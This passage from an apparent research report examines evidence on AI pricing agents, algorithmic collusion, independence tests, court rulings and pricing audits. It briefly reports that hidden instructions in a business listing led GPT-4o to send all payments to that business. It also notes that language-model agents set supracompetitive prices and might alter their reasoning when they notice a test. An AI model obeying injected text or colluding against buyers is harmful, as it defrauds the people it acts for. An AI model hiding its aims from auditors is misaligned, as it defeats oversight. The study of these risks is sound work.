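*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market at Microsoft in which 100 AI customer agents dealt with 300 AI business agents, which represented invented restaurants or building contractors. The customer agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

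Welfare here is the customers' total benefit. When a customer gets everything on their list, their benefit is twice the list's average price minus what they pay. Suppose someone wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with parking. If they buy it for $18, their benefit is $40 − $18 = $22. If the restaurant has no parking, the meal is counted as worth nothing and the customer loses $18.

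When each customer agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents used an ordinary search tool, and it fell further when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

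The customer agents also shared a bias toward the first offer they received. Every model chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If most buyers used such agents, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their product or cutting their price. The shared bias would weaken price competition even if the buyers' agents didn't coordinate.

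Some models were also easy to mislead. Hidden instructions in a business's description often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date. Because the agents didn't learn from one round to the next, the experiment couldn't have detected tacit collusion.

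*BazaarBench* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the effect of a model from the effect of its surroundings. It starts with 100 agents that all run on one model and trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. It then moves 20 of them to another model while the other 80 keep the original. Three starting markets, five replacement models and three sets of instructions give 45 combinations. It runs each combination only once, so a difference between any two could be due to chance.

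### Agents in public

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million reported sign-ups by February 2, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million.

The top 10% of posts on the site received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), so the average post in that group received about 260 times as many as the average post outside it. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that highly connected agents interacted mainly with poorly connected ones, whereas popular people in human networks tend to interact with each other slightly more than chance would predict.

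Millions of independent voters would be unlikely to concentrate their votes this way unless they saw the same few posts or had similar tastes. The agents might copy each other's votes, similar models might like similar posts, or the site might show popular posts to more agents. Vote totals alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and only copying involves agents responding to one another.

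Agents may not have written all the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which found millions of exposed access keys and called Moltbook a network that "any human can control". One person could also register many agents. The number of accounts is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of independent participants, as in the used-car market.

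*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also questions whether the agents really interact. It concludes that the activity may be a thin imitation of human conversation, or that any social behaviour among agents takes a very different form. Moltbook, which Meta bought in March 2026, shows that agents can fill a public site with posts, but it offers little evidence about markets because agents give up nothing when they vote.

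Payments are better evidence in this respect. *Anduin* (2026) uses 157 days of payment records from x402, which it describes as the largest marketplace for AI agents. Agents there choose and pay for online services. A service's popularity can be a misleading guide to its quality, because a dishonest provider can set up its own wallets and pay itself repeatedly to climb the rankings. *Anduin* proposes ratings based on how money flows between wallets, and proves a minimum amount that an attacker would have to spend to manipulate them. Such ratings can make it expensive to fake customers, but the payment records don't show who controls each wallet.

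In Project Deal, Anthropic knew whom each agent represented, so the trial is more informative about individual deals. But the participants were colleagues trading mostly cheap items, so they had little opportunity or reason to form a cartel.

### Older pricing software

The best field evidence concerns pricing software that predates language model agents. These programs set prices using numbers such as sales, costs and rivals' prices. Many learn from the results, but they don't read instructions in ordinary language or write plans. Findings about them show what automated pricing can do in a real market, but may not apply to language models.

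#### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

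Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins anyway. A well-run station might be quicker both to buy software and to raise its profits. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of other stations in its brand that had done so, assuming that head offices helped their stations pay for it. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

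The increase was much larger for stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all adopted, compared with markets where none had. Harrington (2024) quotes the researchers' conclusion that margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted. An earlier draft by Assad and the same co-authors gave lower figures, 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs in which both adopted.

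If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations whose rivals didn't have it. Instead, the effect depended on what neighbouring stations did, which is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

The stations' reactions support this. Where all the local stations had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This makes undercutting less profitable, as in the theory of tacit collusion. A simple promise to match rivals' prices would produce the same pattern.

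The study has three weaknesses. The researchers inferred adoption from behaviour, so some "adopters" may have changed their habits for other reasons. A brand's head office might also have changed its general strategy when it introduced the software. Finally, the researchers could not tell from the data whether neighbouring stations used the same program, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software.

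Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which made the study possible. The same disclosure lets pricing software monitor every competitor.

#### Markups across the American economy

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, looked for a similar effect across many industries. They counted job advertisements that asked for AI skills and mentioned pricing. Such jobs grew more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs between 2010 and 2024, but made up only about 1.5% at their peak in 2021.

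Adams and colleagues then compared companies' growth from 2010 to 2023. They measured markup as the ratio of sales to the cost of the goods sold. Each additional percentage point in the share of a company's pricing jobs that required AI skills was associated with an additional 0.259% growth in its markup. For a company whose share rose from zero to 15%, roughly Amazon's level, this implies about 3.9% more growth over the 13 years, so a markup that would otherwise have been 1.50 would be about 1.56.

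This is a correlation, and not a very robust one. Companies that adopted AI pricing were larger and more productive to begin with, and the correlation was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these and other initial characteristics. When they split companies by size, only medium-sized ones showed a clear increase in markups.

Even if AI pricing did raise markups, coordination might not be the reason. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what different customers will pay. Their model has no competitors, so it can't represent collusion. The same average markup could come from companies independently getting better at price discrimination, or from sellers no longer undercutting each other.

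Job advertisements also miss companies that rent their pricing software, so a landlord who subscribed to another company's software would not appear as an adopter. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), a Kansas City Fed summary by two of the researchers and a colleague, lists the consulting firm Deloitte as the company with the most AI pricing advertisements. Some of Deloitte's recruits presumably work on other companies' prices.

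#### RealPage and American rents

RealPage sells such software to landlords. Every day it recommends rents for their available apartments, and landlords are free to ignore the recommendations. In 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued the company and some large property managers. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage's recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords and that the company discouraged landlords from setting rents independently. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina alleged landlords had used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

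The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, stating that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions". RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate recommendations. It may still train its software on such data if they are at least a year old, according to Fortune (2025). ProPublica reported that RealPage also agreed to end the market surveys it used to gather such information. The company agreed to accept a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025).

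A judge approved RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice and several states in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had already paid $7 million to settle with several states and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. The case against another landlord, LivCor, ended in a consent judgment that summer (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

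The settlement doesn't establish whether the software raised rents. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), a representative of the company argues that the software lowered them. Confidential data include the rents tenants actually pay, which are usually below advertised rents. If neighbouring apartments are advertised at $2,000 but let for $1,900, software that uses the lower figure may well recommend a lower rent. But this argument compares the software using one kind of data with the same software using another, not with each landlord setting rents alone.

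The settlement restores some kinds of independence more than others. RealPage can no longer pass current confidential data from one landlord to another, which restricts indirect communication. But landlords can still use the same program, and it can learn from their pooled data after a year's delay, so they do not learn separately. Restricting data would not prevent the mechanism in Cao and Hu's model, where similar advice from one AI system is enough to keep prices high, but nobody has shown that this mechanism operates in the rental market.

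### Language models that set real prices

Public information about language models that set prices consists mostly of announcements and small trials. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* mentions Project Vend, in which Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that it was using generative AI to determine part of its domestic fares.

Neither example shows whether agents coordinate. Project Vend put one agent in charge of one shop, so it could expose poor pricing but not collusion between rival agents. Delta competes with other airlines, but its announcement doesn't establish how much freedom the system has or whether competitors on the same routes use similar systems. "Generative AI" might also mean a system very different from the language model agents in laboratory experiments.

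A US Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". The experiments make this a reasonable concern, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that language model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. A study like the German one would also be harder to do, because a firm can change how a language model sets prices by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. A sudden change in the firm's pricing might therefore mark a new prompt rather than the adoption of the model.

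## How to test whether agents are acting independently

Anyone with a dated record of what several agents did can test whether they acted independently, without knowing which models they ran on. The tester works out what the record would look like if the agents were independent. The tester then controls for causes that affect all of them, such as costs, demand or the difficulty of a question, and measures how much dependence remains.

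### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose two hotels use pricing agents, and over eight nights both charge their high price on the same four nights. There are 70 ways to choose four nights out of eight, so if the second hotel had chosen its four nights at random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1/70, or 1.4%. Statisticians call this a permutation test because it compares the real record with every possible reordering of it.

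Eight nights provide very little data. The hotels would match on at least three of their four high-priced nights in 17 of the 70 orderings (24%), so a single mismatch would leave almost no evidence of a link. Too few matches are also suspicious. Hotels that took turns, like the road contractors who alternated their bids, would never both charge the high price on the same night, which also has a 1/70 chance of happening if the hotels set prices independently. A tester looking for either pattern should double the probability from 1/70 to 2/70 (2.9%).

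Hotels may have innocent reasons to charge more on the same nights. If half the nights are at weekends, the tester can allow for this by reordering the second hotel's prices separately among weekend nights and among midweek nights. If agents set prices for two nights at a time, the eight nights contain only four decisions, so the tester has to move each pair of prices as a block.

| What the tester allows for | Possible orderings | Chance of a perfect match |
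|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 1.4% |
| Weekends, with two high prices at weekends and two midweek | 36 | 2.8% |
| Prices that last two nights | 6 | 17% |
| Weekends, with all four high prices at weekends | 1 | 100% |

Controlling for too many factors can hide a real link between agents. For example, two hotels that had agreed to raise their prices at weekends would pass the test for independence in the last row. The result depends on which factors the tester holds fixed, as Jo and colleagues showed with the difficulty of test questions.

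The test also doesn't show why the agents' choices are linked. In a simulation, the tester can find out more by pairing agents from different runs. These agents never interacted, so anything they have in common must come from their model, instructions or circumstances. Suppose two agents make the same choice in 70% of rounds when they share a market and in 62% when they come from different runs, while independent agents would agree in 50%. Shared causes then account for 12 of the 20 extra percentage points of agreement, and the agents' effect on each other accounts for the other 8.

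A tester who controls the agents can also raise one agent's price at random moments and see whether the other's price follows. Fish and colleagues used a similar method when they inserted sentences about price wars into an agent's plan.

### Why one agent's record is not enough

These tests require both hotels' records, matched by date, because dependence is a relationship between agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows formally that comparing one agent's prices or bids with a competitive benchmark cannot detect collusion that leaves each agent's own distribution unchanged.

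A firm can use its rivals' published prices to check whether its own agent is acting independently. To test with confidential data, the firms would have to pool it, and landlords and hotels have ended up in court over that kind of pooling. A regulator, or a platform that hosts all the sellers, is better placed to run the test.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Agents can become dependent on one another without seeing each other's choices. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the other agents' guesses or how many others there were.

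Agents that all reason alike get stuck in this game. Suppose the target is 247. If all ten guess 24, the total is 240, and if all ten guess 25, it is 250, so the group swings between the two. To win, the agents have to make different guesses that add up to 247, such as seven guessing 25 and three guessing 24.

#### What Riedl measured

Riedl used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are statistically independent. If two fair coins always land the same way up, seeing one gives one bit of information about the other.

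Synergy is information that is available only from a combination of sources. If you toss two fair coins and look at only one, you have no information about whether they match until you see the other. Redundancy is information that each of several agents' guesses contains on its own.

Riedl's main measures were:

- **Pairs:** how much two agents' current guesses reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone.
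- **The group's error:** how well the distance between the total and the target predicts that distance in the next round, minus the sum of what each agent's guess predicts. If ten agents all provide the same information, this subtracts it ten times, so even a well-coordinated group can score below zero.
- **Triplets:** how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error.

Riedl compared each group's scores with scores from shuffled versions of its record. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which erases lasting roles such as usually guessing high. Another moved blocks of rounds to different points in the game. According to Riedl's appendix, the blocks moved for all agents at once, so guesses from the same round stayed together. This second shuffle tests whether the order of the rounds matters, whereas reordering only one hotel's nights tests whether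 the two hotels are linked.

Unconnected agents could also produce a meaningful order, because they all react to the same "too high" or "too low" feedback. Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline of simulated agents that don't coordinate and always guess the midpoint of the range still open to them. Subtracting their behaviour from the real agents' removes much of the effect of this shared feedback.

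#### What the instructions changed

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first, plain version recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The second gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The third also told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

| Instructions | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Triplets predicted the group's error | Pair synergy beyond the stricter baseline |
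|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No | No |
| Persona | 44% | No | No |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes | Yes |

The last column sorts guesses into three levels, while the others use two. Synergy between pairs was most common with the first two sets of instructions, but agents reacting separately to the same feedback could have produced it. Only the agents told to think about others passed the stricter test. One of them explained that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

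The evidence for coordination in that last condition is weaker than it may look. The condition passed the stricter test (p = 0.025) but failed a simpler one that only removed trends over time (p = 0.991). On the measure based on the group's error, 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) gave a significant result individually, when chance alone would produce about 30. Riedl obtained a highly significant result by combining all the p-values, a method that can detect a weak effect spread over many groups even when few of them are significant individually.

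The three sets of instructions also led to similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

The agents in each group ran on the same model and could not communicate, yet a few sentences in their instructions changed how their guesses related to each other. Anyone who claims that agents act independently therefore has to specify their instructions as well as their model.

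### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator might hope to find collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. They identified the factors each model cited in its reasoning as influences on its decisions, such as its rival's price or its own sales. They then checked which factors' past values helped predict later values. They scored the reasoning as more faithful the more its stated links overlapped with these predictive links.

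This table shows the three commercial models and two of the six open ones in markets with two sellers. A profit index of 0 again means competitive profits, 1 means monopoly profits, and a negative value means sellers earned less than they would under competition.

| Model | Profit index | Faithfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
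| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 gave the most faithful account of its pricing and still earned well above the competitive profit. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and faithfulness across the nine models (p = 0.43), but recalculating it from their published table gives +0.50. Neither correlation is significant, and nine models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction. Neither result supports treating faithful reasoning as a sign of competitive pricing.

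Reading agents' reasoning can still help reveal coordination. Lee and Park also compared what agents wrote about competing or cooperating with whether they priced below or above their rival's last price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to a monopoly, and its stated intentions matched its prices better than any other model's. A regulator who read its reasoning could have seen that it meant to cooperate, but a check for inconsistencies between its words and actions would have found little.

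Lee and Park suggest giving an agent hypothetical competitor prices and checking whether it responds as its reasoning implies. They warn that an agent might change its reasoning if it noticed the test. They also recommend examining actual prices, which requires data from the whole market.

### What a court looks for

A statistical link between competitors' prices is not illegal in itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

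In price-fixing cases, plaintiffs can prove an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel conduct alone is not enough, because each competitor might have made the same decision independently. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct against a company's own interests, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

Conduct against a company's own interests may be a less reliable sign of agreement when algorithms set the prices. In Hansen and colleagues' study, sellers using bandit algorithms had no agreement but still passed up the profit from undercutting, because they never discovered it.

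#### Two groups of casino-hotels

The plaintiffs in the Third Circuit case, who had stayed at casino-hotels in Atlantic City, allege that the hotels sent current, confidential prices and occupancy figures to the same software, Cendyn's Rainmaker, and accepted its recommended room rates 90% of the time. Casino-hotels used to keep rooms cheap to attract gamblers, so higher rates would be a marked change.

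Lawyers call this alleged arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub, each hotel's dealings with it form a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels would be the rim. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels. In July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal and allowed the case to continue. It ruled that the allegations were sufficient but did not decide whether they were true.

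According to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

The two rulings may be reconcilable. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus that these claims can proceed if plaintiffs allege that competitors gave the software company confidential data, which it pooled to recommend prices. Without pooled data, courts would dismiss a claim that the software's users had agreed with each other. That approach would not cover Cao and Hu's mechanism, in which sellers overcharge because the same model gives them similar advice.

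#### State laws on shared algorithms

Several states have made it easier to challenge shared pricing software. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers every industry. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to companies in the petrol market, quotes its main provisions. The law bars anyone from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. Such algorithms include any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices.

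The California law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Plaintiffs still have to prove the conspiracy later.

New York's law applies only to housing. It took effect on December 15, 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects data, such as rents, from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations has made an unlawful agreement, so a tenant doesn't have to show a separate understanding between landlords. The text includes historical data,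 so it appears to cover the year-old data that RealPage's federal settlement still allows.

Since January 1, 2026, Connecticut has banned software that uses confidential competitor data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. New Jersey's law goes further. The Governor's Office announced its signing in July 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

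The committee version of the New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) bans both express and tacit agreements between landlords. It defines a tacit agreement as mutual consent shown without spoken or written communication, which a pattern of conduct may demonstrate. It also covers recommendations that facilitate such an agreement when two or more landlords receive them from the same or a very similar algorithm, even if the landlords' data isn't pooled. This comes close to Cao and Hu's mechanism, but two landlords who asked the same chatbot for advice without knowing of each other could hardly have given mutual consent.

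A bill in Congress would presume an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. It was with a Senate committee in January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

#### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements or through "concerted practices", in which they knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that each company must decide its own policy independently, but may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. Under *Wood Pulp* (1993), parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

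The Court applied these rules to shared software in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system had sent travel agencies a message that it was capping online discounts at 3%. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or produced other contrary evidence, such as regularly giving larger discounts. Proof that the message was sent did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. When sellers' algorithms only respond to each other's public prices, there is no such message for the sellers to reject.

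### Auditing what an algorithm earns

An audit does not need evidence of an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing whether a seller has passed up profits that a competitive seller would have taken. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes all the rounds at that price and calculates how much more the seller could have earned by charging a different price in those rounds while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The average loss across all the prices it charged is the seller's calibrated regret, and the seller passes if this is low.

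In the bandit example, if both sellers always charge 0.8, each earns 0.192 per round but could earn 0.256 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of 0.064 and would fail a strict audit. If both charge 0.4, neither could have done better, so both pass. Sellers who keep prices high only because they fear retaliation also fail, because the calculation holds their rivals' prices fixed.

The audit needs only one seller's data because it doesn't measure dependence between sellers' prices. Two hotels that both charge more at weekends pass the audit if that is the most profitable response to weekend demand.

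A looser audit would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price for the whole period. Suppose a rival charges 0.4 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the other half, and the seller responds with 0.4 and 0.6. The seller earns 0.198 on average. The best single price, about 0.47, would have earned 0.196, so the seller passes. But it still overcharged in the rounds at 0.6, when a price of 0.53 would have earned slightly more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that when algorithms meet only the looser standard, an opponent can manipulate them into charging supracompetitive prices.

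Auditors usually don't know what a seller would have earned at prices it never tried. The original method therefore required algorithms to give every price some chance of being chosen. The refined version relaxes this requirement and uses the highest regret consistent with the data. This protects buyers, but an honest seller with too little data may fail the test.

A seller can also cheat by overstating its costs. Costs are zero in the bandit example, but if each unit cost 0.53 to make, a price of 0.8 would be the best response to a rival charging 0.8. A seller that convinced the auditor of that cost could charge the monopoly price and pass, so the auditor would need to see invoices as well as prices.

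"Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined" interprets the audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which a seller that failed the audit would be breaking the law whatever its intentions. Such a rule would go beyond the Sherman Act's ban on agreements in restraint of trade, because the sellers in Hansen and colleagues' study would fail the audit without having agreed to anything. The rule would also put more pressure on firms to check what their algorithms have learned.

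### What a simulation should report

A researcher who assumes independent agents can show how much depends on that assumption. The advice here is this report's own.

The simplest addition is to repeat the simulation with different correlations between the agents' errors. Values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 would cover most of the range that Kohli and Spiro measured in language models. The researcher should state whether the correlation is between errors, hidden scores or final decisions, because the three can differ greatly for the same agents.

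The researcher should also compare a run in which all agents share a model with one that mixes models from different companies. Both runs need the same instructions, or an effect of wording could be mistaken for a difference between models. If the agents learn, the researcher should compare shared learning with separate learning.

A further run should let agents form coalitions by exchanging messages, making payments or pursuing a common goal. Comparing it with the original run shows what the assumption of independence excluded. This comparison is informative only if the agents have their own objectives, which Lalmohammed's agents lack. The researcher should report outcomes separately for the agents, the people they act for and outsiders, because a coalition can raise total gains while buyers lose.

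For all of these runs, researchers should report the spread of outcomes as well as the average. In the calculations for Lalmohammed's simulation, correlated approvals left the average unchanged but made steps with few approvals much more common. Detecting rare outcomes also takes many runs. If a market collapses in one run out of 20, a researcher who does 20 runs has a 36% chance of never seeing a collapse, and needs about 60 runs to cut that chance to 5%.

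The researcher should also publish each agent's choice in every round, since averages would not allow anybody else to repeat even the two-hotel test.
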